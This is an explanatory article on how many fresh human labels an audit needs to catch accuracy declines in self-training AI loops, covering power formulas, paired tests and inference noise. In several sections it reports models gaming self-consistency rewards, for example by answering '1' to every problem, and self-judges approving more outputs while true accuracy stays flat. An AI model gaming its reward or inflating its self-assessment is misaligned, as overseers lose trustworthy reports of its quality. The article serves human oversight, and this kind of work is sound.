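# How many fresh human labels it takes to catch a decline in a self-training model

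## What does an audit of a self-training loop measure?

A self-training loop repeatedly trains an AI model on data that the model itself generated or graded. Developers build such loops because training ordinarily requires someone to supply correct answers or a program that can check the model's answers. This is expensive, and on the hardest problems nobody may be able to supply either.

A self-training loop's internal scores come from the same model that makes the mistakes, so they can rise while the model gets worse. An audit is an outside check in which people mark the model's outputs as right or wrong on a small random set of current inputs, called the audit sample. They keep those marks out of training and out of every choice about what to train on. The audit estimates the model's true accuracy, which is the share of its outputs that are correct over the whole distribution of inputs.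 Human labels take time and money, so the practical problem is finding the smallest number that will still catch a decline.

### One round, step by step

Many published loops train language models on mathematics, where a program can easily compare final answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, built a simple one. A single step runs like this:

1. The current model receives 16 problems without their answers and writes 32 solutions to each.
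2. A program reads the final answer off each solution and treats the most common answer to a problem as if it were the true one. Every solution that ends in this majority answer earns a reward of 1. The rest earn 0.
3. A reinforcement-learning update changes the model's parameters so that the rewarded solutions become more probable.
4. The updated model starts again on new problems, and from now on its votes set the rewards.

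After some number of these steps, the developer saves the model as a checkpoint. The whole pass from generating data to saving a new checkpoint is one round.

Step 2, the filter, varies between loops. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, sort the filters that rely only on the model into two families, those that reward agreement between several answers and those that reward the model's confidence in a single answer. Other loops use a model to grade the outputs. None of these filters checks the outputs against the truth. Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, argue more generally that a system that generates its own training data has no internal criterion for telling good data from bad, so the signal that selects the data has to come from outside the system.

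### Why the loop's score can rise while accuracy falls

Majority voting often works because correct solutions share the same answer, while wrong answers tend to scatter. Suppose 14 of a model's 32 solutions to a problem reach the correct answer and the other 18 spread over a dozen different errors. The vote picks the correct answer, and training makes it more common. If on another problem 14 solutions share one mistake, 10 are correct and 8 scatter, the vote picks the mistake, and training makes that more common instead. The loop's score is its average reward, the share of solutions that match the vote, which is 14/32 on both problems. If training then pushes both to full agreement, the score rises to 1 on both, while accuracy goes to 100% on the first and zero on the second.

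A model can also earn reward without doing any mathematics. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model that gives the same answer to every problem is perfectly self-consistent, so it earns the highest possible reward.

Selection can inflate a score even without a biased vote. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzes a loop that scores its starting system and 99 proposed changes on a fixed set of development tasks and accepts each change that beats the best score so far. If none of the changes helps, noise in the scores still leads the loop, on average, to accept 4.2 of them and report a final score about 2.5 standard deviations of that noise above the start. With a standard deviation of three points, the average reported gain would be about 7.5 points, with no real improvement. This calculation assumes that the errors in the scores are independent.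 On a shared set of tasks they usually are not, and the inflation can then be much smaller. In either case, an audit on tasks that were not used for selection would show an average gain of zero.

A judge can also become less accurate over time. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge passed 72% of its outputs early on and 94% later, while hidden accuracy stayed at 20% in all three repetitions. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors, so a second AI judge would have been a weak safeguard in that study.

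### A loop that doubled its accuracy and then lost it

The main experiment by Shafayat and colleagues is the clearest record of a full rise and fall. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model with seven billion parameters, on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition-style problems. They trained a comparison copy on the same problems with the true answers. They tested both on competition problems from outside the training set (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC), averaging over 32 attempts per problem.

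For the first few hundred steps, the self-trained model's accuracy rose about as fast as that of the comparison model, which was trained on true answers. It peaked between steps 400 and 600, at roughly twice its starting level and about 75% of what the comparison model eventually reached. Then it collapsed, while the comparison model kept improving slowly. The loop's own reward jumped at the moment of the collapse, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen it reach its highest level just as the model stopped working. The statistical distance between the model's outputs and those of the original model jumped at the same time. By step 1,200, the model was answering every problem with the number 1, next to a string of incoherent text.

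The collapse depended on the training data. On an easier set of 12,000 problems, the self-trained model matched the comparison model, though it also collapsed when training went beyond two passes through the set. Training on the easiest third of DAPO produced no collapse in three passes. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also failed on the full DAPO set. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that on hard problems a model can reach agreement more easily than it can find solutions. These results fit that explanation but don't confirm it.

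They also tested a remedy similar to an audit. They held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, with its true answers and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other tests was near its best at the same point. This is encouraging for small samples, but the fall in accuracy was large and so easy to detect. The procedure also checked the same problems repeatedly, which creates problems discussed under "Why must the labels be new in each round?".

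Other groups have found the same pattern, though not in every setting. He and colleagues report a rise and then a fall with every filter of this kind that they tried. The timing depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, and training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that majority voting improved only specialist mathematics models. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as its outputs converged on a single answer.

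However, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that, on five models, the parameter updates produced by majority votes and by true answers pointed in the same direction on average. An update sums over a whole batch of problems, so errors peculiar to single problems push in unrelated directions and cancel. A problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one batch, the vote was wrong on 76 problems, but the update still moved the model towards the right answer on 82% of them. The update kept its direction when the researchers flipped up to 30% of the true labels at random, but not when they flipped the same fraction by a rule that applied to every problem.

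This helps explain why such loops work as often as they do. It also makes the share of wrong votes a poor warning sign, because the damage comes from errors that follow a common pattern. The agreement is only local, though. Wilson and colleagues found that training on true answers still ended ahead over a full run. A developer therefore has reason to expect a gain at first, but has no good way to know from inside the loop when the gain will end.

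### Three shapes of decline

An older paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), studies models that train on text from their predecessors, with no vote or reward. These models lose rare content first. If an item makes up one in a thousand examples and each generation produces 1,000 examples for the next, the item appears once on average, but about 37% of such datasets don't contain it. If a model only reproduces what it saw, the loss is permanent. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare content early collapse. In late collapse, the outputs shrink towards a narrow set that bears little resemblance to the original data.

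They tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model, by fine-tuning each generation on text that the previous one had written. When they kept none of the original text, performance worsened, which the paper reports as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text). Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the starting model continued with more on architecture, but the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation, the loss was minor. Those runs also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original data. Later research also supports keeping the original data. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites several works in which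 adding generated data to the original data, instead of replacing the original, kept the error within bounds.

How a decline unfolds and where it occurs both matter for an audit. The example from here on is a model that is correct on 90% of inputs.

In a **sudden collapse**, accuracy drops from 90% to about 20% within a round or two, as in the DAPO run. Ten labels would be enough to detect this, because a model with 90% accuracy gets five or more out of ten wrong less than once in 500 tries. The timing of audits matters more than their size, since a developer who audits only every tenth round can spend nine rounds training a broken model.

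Slow drift is harder to catch. If accuracy falls by one point per round, it takes five rounds to go from 90% to 85%, and the change in each round is far too small to detect with a modest sample. The developer has to compare checkpoints that are further apart or pool evidence from many rounds.

Self-training can also cause **damage confined to a few kinds of input**. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 30% on one input in twenty and stays the same on the others. The model has become useless to people who depend on those inputs, but overall accuracy has fallen only three points, to 87%. The loss of rare content in the experiments of Shumailov and colleagues is an example. Another is ECG-RSI, a loop described by Chen and colleagues, whose average gains on seven outside benchmarks were 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points over three rounds. The average was still rising in the last round, although three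 of the seven benchmarks had started to fall. An audit that draws inputs from the whole distribution will include few of the affected ones, and the remedy is to sample the vulnerable kinds of input separately.

A single loop can go through more than one of these. Rare inputs may fail first and the rest later.

### How often anyone checks

Chen and colleagues conducted a census of evaluation practices in research on recursive self-improvement, the idea that a system's improvements should help it produce further ones. This field is wider than self-training because some of its loops rewrite prompts or code without changing the model's parameters. They searched titles and abstracts on the preprint server arXiv for "recursive self-improvement" and its close variants, up to 17 October 2026, and found 173 records. Of these, 114 ran a loop, evaluated the result and claimed an improvement, and 90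 described their own loop as recursive self-improvement. The researchers recorded what each of those 90 reported. They counted a check as an audit only if it was separate from the choices made inside the loop, and they separately recorded who or what did the grading.

| What the study reports | Studies (of 90) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the development tasks | 81 | 90% |
| Evaluation on tasks that no selection step had used | 54 | 60% |
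| Audits at several rounds or checkpoints | 39 | 43% |
| Two or more complete reruns of the loop, each with an audit | 20 | 22% |
| Audit scores next to the loop's own scores for the same rounds | 10 | 11% |

Even these figures are probably too high in the second row. An AI assistant did the first pass of the coding. A human then independently coded a random 30 of the studies, and a third reader, who did not know which codes were whose, sided with the human in 174 of 177 disagreements. After this check, 45% of the sampled studies that use the label had evaluation on unused tasks, and 14% had audited reruns. The census also misses loops whose authors do not use the phrase, and it can record only what papers report.

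Audited reruns show whether a method would succeed again from the same start. Someone operating one loop who wants to know whether this week's checkpoint is worse than last week's needs an audit at each round, preferably shown beside the loop's own score so that any gap between the two is visible. Only ten of the 90 studies published that.

In 24 of the 114 studies, gains on the loop's own measure carried over only partly, or not at all, to an audit. In seven of those, the audited gains reversed in later rounds or failed to recur in other runs. The figure of 24 in 114 is not a failure rate, because 64 of the other 90 studies did not report their scores in a form that would have revealed a gap between the loop's measure and an audit.

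### What 100 labels can show

In the earlier example, the latest round of training may have lowered the model's accuracy from 90% to 85%. To find out, the developer draws 100 current inputs at random and has people mark the outputs.

In a random sample, every input has the same chance of being selected. If labellers skip inputs that are tedious to check, the audit measures the model only on the more convenient ones, and a larger sample makes that estimate more precise without making it represent all inputs. Using an old benchmark instead of current inputs causes the same problem.

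A random sample still varies by luck. This variation is usually measured by the standard error, which for a share *p* of correct answers among *n* labels is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 90% accuracy and 100 labels it is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or three percentage points. At 85% it is about 3.6 points. Most sample results fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so a model still at 90% will usually get between 84 and 96 of the 100 right, and a model that has dropped to 85% will usually get between 78 and 92. These ranges overlap heavily, and a result of 88 is ordinary for either model.

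The validation set used by Shafayat and colleagues has 174 problems. With one answer to each, the same formula gives a standard error of at most 3.8 points, whatever the accuracy. That is small enough to detect a collapse, but too large to detect a drift of one point per round.

No audit result is conclusive, so the developer needs to decide in advance when to raise an alarm. Suppose the threshold is 16 wrong answers. A model that is still at 90% will reach it by chance in about 4% of audits. This is the false alarm rate, the chance of reporting a decline when there is none. A model that has fallen to 85% will reach it in about 43% of audits, so the audit would miss this five-point drop more often than it caught it. The chance of detecting a real decline of a given size is called the power of the audit.

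Loosening the rule to raise the alarm at 14 wrong answers increases power to about 65%, but it also triples the false alarm rate to about 12%, and each false alarm may lead the developer to discard a good checkpoint or halt a run. Power also depends on the size of the drop. The same 100 labels that miss most falls to 85% would catch a fall to 60% almost every time, so a statement that an audit "found no decline" is not very informative unless it includes the size of decline the audit could have detected.

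All of these figures assume that the old accuracy of 90% is known exactly, that the model would give the same answer if asked twice, and that the people marking the answers make no mistakes. Even then, 100 labels are too few to reliably catch a five-point drop. When we are free to choose the decision rule, reducing both false alarms and missed declines requires more labels or more information from each one. Halving the standard error by collecting more labels takes four times as many.

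## How many labels does one audit need to catch a given drop?

Before drawing a sample, a developer has to decide how small a drop is worth catching, how many false alarms are tolerable and how often the audit may miss a real drop, and these choices largely determine the number of labels. A common convention is a false alarm rate of 5% and power of 80%. With these settings, catching a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% takes about 250 labels if the developer knows the old accuracy exactly. If the old accuracy is an estimate, the number can more than double, though running both checkpoints on the same inputs can reduce it.

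### The formula for a known baseline

Suppose long experience has established that the old checkpoint gets 90% of inputs right, so only the new checkpoint needs labels. The alarm threshold, here a share of correct answers, has to meet two conditions:

- If accuracy is still 90%, only 5% of samples may fall below the threshold. Sample results roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard errors below its mean. The threshold therefore belongs 1.645 standard errors below 90%.
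- If accuracy has dropped to 85%, 80% of samples must fall below the threshold. In a normal distribution, 80% lies below the point 0.842 standard errors above the mean, so the threshold must also be 0.842 standard errors above 85%.

Both conditions hold only if the five points between 90% and 85% have room for both distances. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, and solving for the size *n* gives

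*n* = ( (*z*α √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*β √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁) )²

Here *p*₀ is the old accuracy and *p*₁ is the lower accuracy the audit should catch. The multiplier *z*α, 1.645, comes from the false alarm rate, and *z*β, 0.842, comes from the power. The square roots measure how much a single verdict varies, which is 0.300 at 90% accuracy and 0.357 at 85%. The numerator is then 0.794. Dividing it by the drop, 0.05, and squaring the result gives 252 labels, with the threshold at 86.9% correct.

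Stricter settings require more labels. Raising the power to 95% takes about 470 labels. Keeping the power at 80% but lowering the false alarm rate to 1% takes about 400. The number also depends on the starting accuracy, because verdicts vary most when a model is right half the time. Catching a fall from 50% to 45% takes about 620 labels.

The size of the drop has the largest effect, because the formula squares it. A two-point drop, from 90% to 88%, takes about 1,470 labels, nearly six times as many as a five-point drop. A one-point drop, as in the earlier example of slow drift, takes about 5,700.

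The formula also assumes that the developer is looking only for a decline. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives a general version for differences in either direction. It splits the 5% between the two directions and replaces 1.645 with 1.96, which raises the number of labels by roughly a quarter. An audit meant only to catch declines doesn't need the extra labels.

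### When the old accuracy is also an estimate

The old accuracy usually comes from an earlier audit, which also had sampling error. If that audit used 250 labels and the developer treats its result as exact, the next audit of 250 labels has a false alarm rate of about 12% instead of 5%. Some of those alarms happen only because the earlier audit overestimated the model's accuracy.

A sound comparison of two separate samples adds their variances. For equal samples, a good approximation is

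*n* = (*z*α + *z*β)² × (*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

The first factor is 2.487², or 6.18. For the fall from 90% to 85%, the result is 538, so the developer needs about 540 labels on each checkpoint. A developer who collects 540 new labels every round can compare each audit with the previous one. A single comparison with no earlier audit to draw on takes 1,080 labels.

A developer can also measure the baseline once with many labels and reuse it. If the old accuracy comes from 2,000 labels, each later audit needs only about 285. This works only while the inputs stay the same. If users start asking harder questions, accuracy falls even though the model hasn't changed, and the developer can't use the old baseline to distinguish that from a decline in the model.

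### Running both checkpoints on the same inputs

Part of the noise in two separate samples comes from the draw of questions. One sample may happen to contain more hard questions than the other. A paired comparison removes this source of noise by running the old and new checkpoints on the same inputs. In the running example, suppose the latest round broke 7% of items, meaning that the old checkpoint got them right and the new one gets them wrong, and repaired 2%:

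| | New checkpoint right | New checkpoint wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint right | 83% | 7% (broken) |
| Old checkpoint wrong | 2% (repaired) | 8% |

The old accuracy is 83 + 7 = 90%, and the new one is 83 + 2 = 85%. The difference comes entirely from the 9% of items on which only one checkpoint is right. The statistician Quinn McNemar built a test on this fact in 1947. If neither checkpoint is better, each of these items is as likely to be repaired as broken, like the toss of a fair coin. If an audit finds 15 broken items and 5 repaired ones, it raises an alarm, because 20 fair tosses give 15 or more heads only 2% of the time. With 14 broken and 6 repaired, it does not raise an alarm, because the probability of 14 or more heads is 5.8%.

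Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use this exact, one-sided form of McNemar's test to detect damage from changes that make models cheaper to run. Their formula for its power depends on the flip rate, the share of items on which exactly one checkpoint is right. Turned around, it gives the number of items:

*n* = (*z*α + *z*β)² × flip rate / drop²

For the example this is 6.18 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 220 items.

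The saving depends on how often the two checkpoints succeed and fail on the same inputs. If their successes were unrelated, 13.5% of items would break and 8.5% would be repaired, for a flip rate of 22%. The formula would then give about 540 items, the same as for two separate samples. If training broke 5% of items and repaired none, about 125 would be enough. Kübler and colleagues point out that the number of examples needed to detect a given drop cannot be calculated without the flip rate.

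A developer can estimate the flip rate from a small pilot. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends basing the sample size on the pilot and adding a margin. On tasks with a single correct answer, a program can find a rough upper limit on the flip rate without any labels by counting how often the two checkpoints answer differently.

The flip rate doesn't measure harm, though. Kübler and colleagues tested compressed versions of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, an open language model, on 25,282 benchmark questions. One version flipped 8.7% of the verdicts without losing accuracy, while another flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points, which the test detected easily. On a larger model, they also detected a loss of 0.3 points with 20,282 questions. By their formula, an audit of that size would catch a true loss of 0.3 points only about two times in three. Some verdicts flip even when the same model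 runs twice, which the next section covers.

Since questions that don't flip add nothing to the test, Kübler and colleagues suggest removing those that are unlikely to flip. They ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and the verdict never changed on 5,604 of them. Removing these nearly halved the benchmark but kept more than 85% of the flips in two later comparisons. This is riskier for a self-training loop, because the next round may break inputs that the old checkpoint always got right, which this method would remove.

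McNemar's test measures the net change, so breaks and repairs can cancel. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) gives the example of a medical update that also rewrites a tenth of a model's legal answers. If the rewrites leave average accuracy the same, the update passes a test based on right and wrong verdicts. Reporting breaks and repairs separately shows changes in correctness, but it still misses a rewrite from one wrong answer to another.

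### Labelling only the disagreements

Pairing also means that people don't have to label all 220 items. If a question has one correct answer and both checkpoints give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the item adds zero to the difference and doesn't need a label.

In the example, the checkpoints must answer differently on the 9% of items where only one is right. Suppose they also give two different wrong answers on another 3%. Both checkpoints must still run on all of the roughly 220 items, but people need to work out the correct answers only for the 12% where the checkpoints disagree, or roughly 27 items. However, the audit now estimates only the difference in accuracy. If it finds that the new checkpoint is five points worse, we can't tell whether accuracy fell from 90% to 85% or from 60% to 55%.

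Balachandran (2026) works out the theory in *Pay Only for Disagreement*. The number of items an audit needs grows with the flip rate, but only the items on which the checkpoints disagree need labels. When most disagreements are also flips, the number of labels therefore grows roughly with the square of the disagreement rate. If the checkpoints disagree on fewer than 1% of inputs, accuracy must have changed by less than one percentage point, and an audit can certify this without any labels.

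In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of the audits of harmless updates ended this way, with a tolerance of one point. When the disagreement rate was too high for that, the median audit took 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every sampled input. Both figures come from a test that may stop at any time, which requires extra labels.

Most of the updates in these experiments were mild, such as retraining a classifier with a different random seed or storing its weights less precisely. The language models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and they classified film reviews and news stories. A round of self-training that lowers accuracy by five points has to change at least 5% of the answers, so zero-label certificates will be rarer in the rounds where they matter most. Comparing two checkpoints' answers also saves no labels on essays, proofs and other long outputs, because the checkpoints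 almost never produce the same text. Balachandran's guarantees exclude open-ended answers that a judge has to grade.

The developer must also decide which disagreements to label before learning how they turned out. If people label items because users complained about them, the sample will contain too many failures and the estimate will be biased.

### The smallest drop that each sample size can catch

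A developer with a fixed budget can solve the formulas for the minimum detectable drop, the smallest fall that the audit will catch with the chosen power. The table assumes a starting accuracy of 90%, a false alarm rate of 5% and power of 80%. The paired column also assumes that training repairs 2% of items.

| Sample size | Known baseline | Two separate samples of this size | Paired comparison |
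|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 points | 19 points | 16 points |
| 100 | 8 points | 13 points | 9 points |
| 200 | 5.7 points | 8.6 points | 5.4 points |
| 500 | 3.5 points | 5.2 points | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2.4 points | 3.6 points | 1.9 points |

The first two rows are rough, for reasons explained under exact methods. Pairing overtakes even a perfectly known baseline in the larger samples because smaller drops involve fewer flips and so less noise.

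Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 1,000 shrinks the smallest detectable drop by a factor of three or four in the first two designs and by nearly five in the paired one.

### Proof of harm or proof of safety

All of these audits let the loop continue unless the labels show that the model got worse. A stricter developer can instead continue only if the labels show that accuracy has not fallen by more than a stated margin. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test and use it to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not much worse than the standard one.

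With 100 labels, a known baseline of 90% and a margin of five points, the two rules lead to very different decisions. The ordinary rule, as before, raises an alarm at 16 wrong answers. The strict rule lets the loop continue only if there are at most 8 wrong answers, because a model at 85% does that well less than 3% of the time.

| True accuracy | Loop continues under the ordinary rule | Loop continues under the strict rule |
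|---|---|---|
| 90% (no decline) | 96% of audits | 32% of audits |
| 85% (five-point decline) | 57% of audits | 3% of audits |

When the sample is small, the ordinary rule lets training continue too easily, so a developer who wants to keep training has an incentive to label as little as possible. The strict rule removes that incentive, but with only 100 labels it would make the developer halt two out of three healthy rounds.

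The strict rule needs about 280 labels to let an unchanged model through 80% of the time. With 282 labels, the loop continues if at most 32 answers are wrong. The strict rule needs slightly more labels than the ordinary rule, which needs 252, because it applies the larger multiplier, 1.645, to the noise at 85% accuracy, where verdicts vary more. A model that has slipped by two points is still within the margin, but distinguishing its 88% accuracy from 85% with the same reliability takes about 820 labels.

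*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) proposes a strict rule of this kind. The rule is to compare the new model with the old one on the same inputs and keep the old one whenever the evidence is inadequate. Small experiments on public sets of handwritten digits certified no upgrades, and the paper leaves open whether language models can pass with realistic budgets.

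A developer can apply both rules to one sample, as Balachandran's procedure does with separate verdicts for "safe" and "regression". Some samples will support neither verdict, so the developer has to decide in advance what happens to the loop in that case. The margin also needs a fixed reference point, such as an early, well-tested checkpoint. If each checkpoint only has to be within five points of the previous one, a loop can lose four points every round and still pass every test.

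### Exact methods for small samples

The formulas treat sample results as normally distributed, which is good enough for planning but less reliable for judging a small sample once the labels are in. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations and checked how often the usual 95% confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) contained the true accuracy. It did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

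This happens because the interval's centre and width both come from the same sample. Suppose a model with 90% accuracy gets 95 out of 100 right. The standard error computed from that result is 2.2 points instead of 3, so the interval runs from 90.7% to 99.3% and excludes the true accuracy. A sample that underestimates accuracy gives a wider interval, which is more likely to include the true value. At 90% accuracy and 100 labels, the usual interval lies entirely above the true accuracy in 5.8% of samples and entirely below it in 1.0%, when each figure should be 2.5%. Most of the intervals that miss therefore overstate the model's accuracy, which is the worse direction for an audit.

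The extreme case is a perfect score. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the computed standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value of 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals on a real benchmark of 20 questions about the use of software tools. They recommend either of two replacements:

- The Wilson interval computes the standard error from each candidate accuracy instead of from the observed one. For 20 out of 20 it runs from 83.9% to 100%.
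- A Bayesian interval starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely and updates on the labels. With *S* correct answers out of *N*, the result is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *S* and 1 + *N* − *S*. The middle 95% of this distribution runs from 83.9% to 99.9% for the perfect score.

A third option, the Clopper-Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. All three take a line or two of code.

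An alarm rule can use exact binomial probabilities, as the rule of 16 wrong answers in 100 does. Wrong answers come in whole numbers, so a threshold rarely gives a false alarm rate of exactly 5%, and the developer has to use the next stricter threshold. The 100-label rule therefore needs a drop of nearly nine points to reach 80% power, instead of the eight in the table. For the five-point drop, an exact rule needs about 270 labels, with an alarm at 36 wrong answers.

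The paired test loses more power to rounding because it counts only the flips. With 20 flips, the closest permissible threshold has a false alarm rate of 2%. Its power at 220 items is therefore somewhat below 80%, and a developer should plan for about a tenth more items. Chen and Li (2026) recover part of this loss in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*. They study tests for improvements, which use the same arithmetic with breaks and repairs swapped. They prove that for 128 or 167 new pairs, a cutoff of 5.7% on the coin-toss probability keeps the overall false alarm rate within 5%, whatever the flip rate. They also find that the normal-distribution version of the test exceeds its stated false alarm rate in small samples. For paired data, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian calculation that models the correlation between the two sets of verdicts, and they provide code for it.

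### Inputs that share a source

None of these methods helps if the items are not independent. Labellers often find it convenient to take several questions about one document, or several variants of one problem, because they read the background only once. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points for ten variants from each of ten templates. A model that can solve one variant can usually solve the others, so the extra variants add little information.

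A standard correction from survey research multiplies the required number of labels by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items per source and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a source are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In Qiu's template problems, *ρ* was about 0.74, so an audit that took ten items per source would need about 1,900 labels instead of 252. For programming tasks from the same software project, *ρ* was around 0.04, and the same audit would need about 340. An audit that draws each input separately from all current inputs doesn't need the correction.

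### The sample sizes that researchers use

Many published evaluations are smaller than these calculations require. The best-known survey, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), covers 117 comparisons based on human ratings from papers at a 2019 conference on language processing. Of these, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and only 18% used more than 200. In simulations with realistic variation between raters, the most common design, three raters and 100 items, could reliably detect only differences of about a fifth of the rating scale or more. Ratings on a scale behave differently from right-or-wrong verdicts, but with either, 100 items are enough to reliably detect only large differences.

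Card and colleagues also examined automatic tests. One popular benchmark of 1,821 film-review sentences could detect improvements of about one point over the best model of the time, but papers claiming a new record on it reported an average gain of 0.57 points. They add that small studies exaggerate the effects they find. An audit with little power detects a drop only when its sample happens to show a large one, so the drop it reports tends to be larger than the real one.

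Even about 1,200 labels per comparison can be too few to detect a small difference in quality. In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) analyzed 4,004 comparisons of translation systems at Microsoft, each with about that many human judgments on a 100-point scale. For English to French, the evaluations could reliably detect a difference of 3.8 points, but the median difference between systems was 1.2. The number of judgments needed rises roughly with the inverse square of the difference. In their simulations, detecting a difference of one point took about 3,400 judgments, and detecting half a point took about 12,500.

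*JudgeSense* (2026) studied how the wording of instructions affects AI judges. On three of the four tasks, about half of the individual results were smaller than the smallest effect their samples could detect. A small measured effect in such a sample is not evidence that the true effect is small. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used samples closer to the size that small effects require. It applied McNemar's test to between 766 and 2,500 pairs of inputs, and the smallest effects it detected were 1.5 to 2.2 points.

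Some developers have cut benchmarks down to a few carefully chosen questions. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested whether such selections rank two models in the same order as the full benchmark. With 25 questions from a benchmark of about 12,000, 51% of the comparisons among models of eight billion parameters were unreliable, meaning they had less than an 80% chance of matching the full benchmark's order. Reliable rankings of similar models often took 250 questions, and at that size a random selection did about as well as specialized methods for choosing questions. They suggest using at least 500 random questions to separate models two points apart.

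That is far below the 1,470 labels needed to detect a two-point drop because ranking is easier. Guessing gets the order right half the time, and a ranking has no false alarm rate to control. Setting *z*α to zero in the paired formula cuts the number of items needed to about a ninth. Five hundred questions may therefore be enough to choose the better of two checkpoints, but too few to justify stopping a loop.

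A developer whose audit design fits none of the formulas can simulate it. In the procedure Card and colleagues describe, the developer assumes a drop and a flip rate, generates thousands of artificial audits, applies the planned test to each, and counts how often it raises an alarm. In *How Many Samples Do We Need?*, Basile, Sarvazyan and González (2026) have released a free Python library, sk-power, that runs such simulations and estimates the minimum detectable effect. The flip rate is usually the least certain assumption, so it makes sense to repeat the simulation over a range of flip rates and budget for a high one.

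## How much of an apparent decline is noise in the model's own answers?

A model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Some of the questions it seems to have started getting wrong after a round of training would have changed anyway if the developer had rerun the old checkpoint. This noise doesn't bias an estimate of average accuracy, but it makes small declines harder to detect, and it can make a list of the problems a model has stopped solving almost worthless.

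### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the program running it draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

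Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. In an experiment for Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the open model Qwen3-235B answered one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

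The variation arises because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the last digits of a result. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that can change which one is more probable, and everything after it may differ. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the effect was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

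Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for serving models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) showed that hardware and numerical precision also affect whether answers match.

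Reproducible answers would not solve the auditor's problem, however. A deterministic server makes each checkpoint repeat the same answer, but training shifts the model's probabilities. When several answers are almost equally likely, the new checkpoint can therefore give a different one even if the model is no better or worse.

### Differences between prompts and between answers

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a score into two parts. One comes from which prompts are drawn, because some are harder than others, and the other comes from the model's varying answers to the same prompt.

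Suppose the model with 90% accuracy is always right on 80% of prompts and right half the time on the other 20%. Its chance of success has a variance of 0.04 across prompts. Randomness in its answers adds a variance of 0.25 on each uncertain prompt, or 0.05 averaged over all prompts. The total is 0.09, which equals the 0.9 × 0.1 in the earlier formula for the standard error. As long as the audit takes one answer per prompt, that formula already includes the model's randomness, so unpaired audits don't need more labels.

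Let *B* be the variance between prompts and *W* the variance between answers to the same prompt. An audit with *n* prompts and *K* answers to each has

variance of the estimate = (*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

If people label every answer, the budget is *T* = *nK* labels. Substituting *n* = *T*/*K* gives

variance of the estimate = (*KB* + *W*) / *T*

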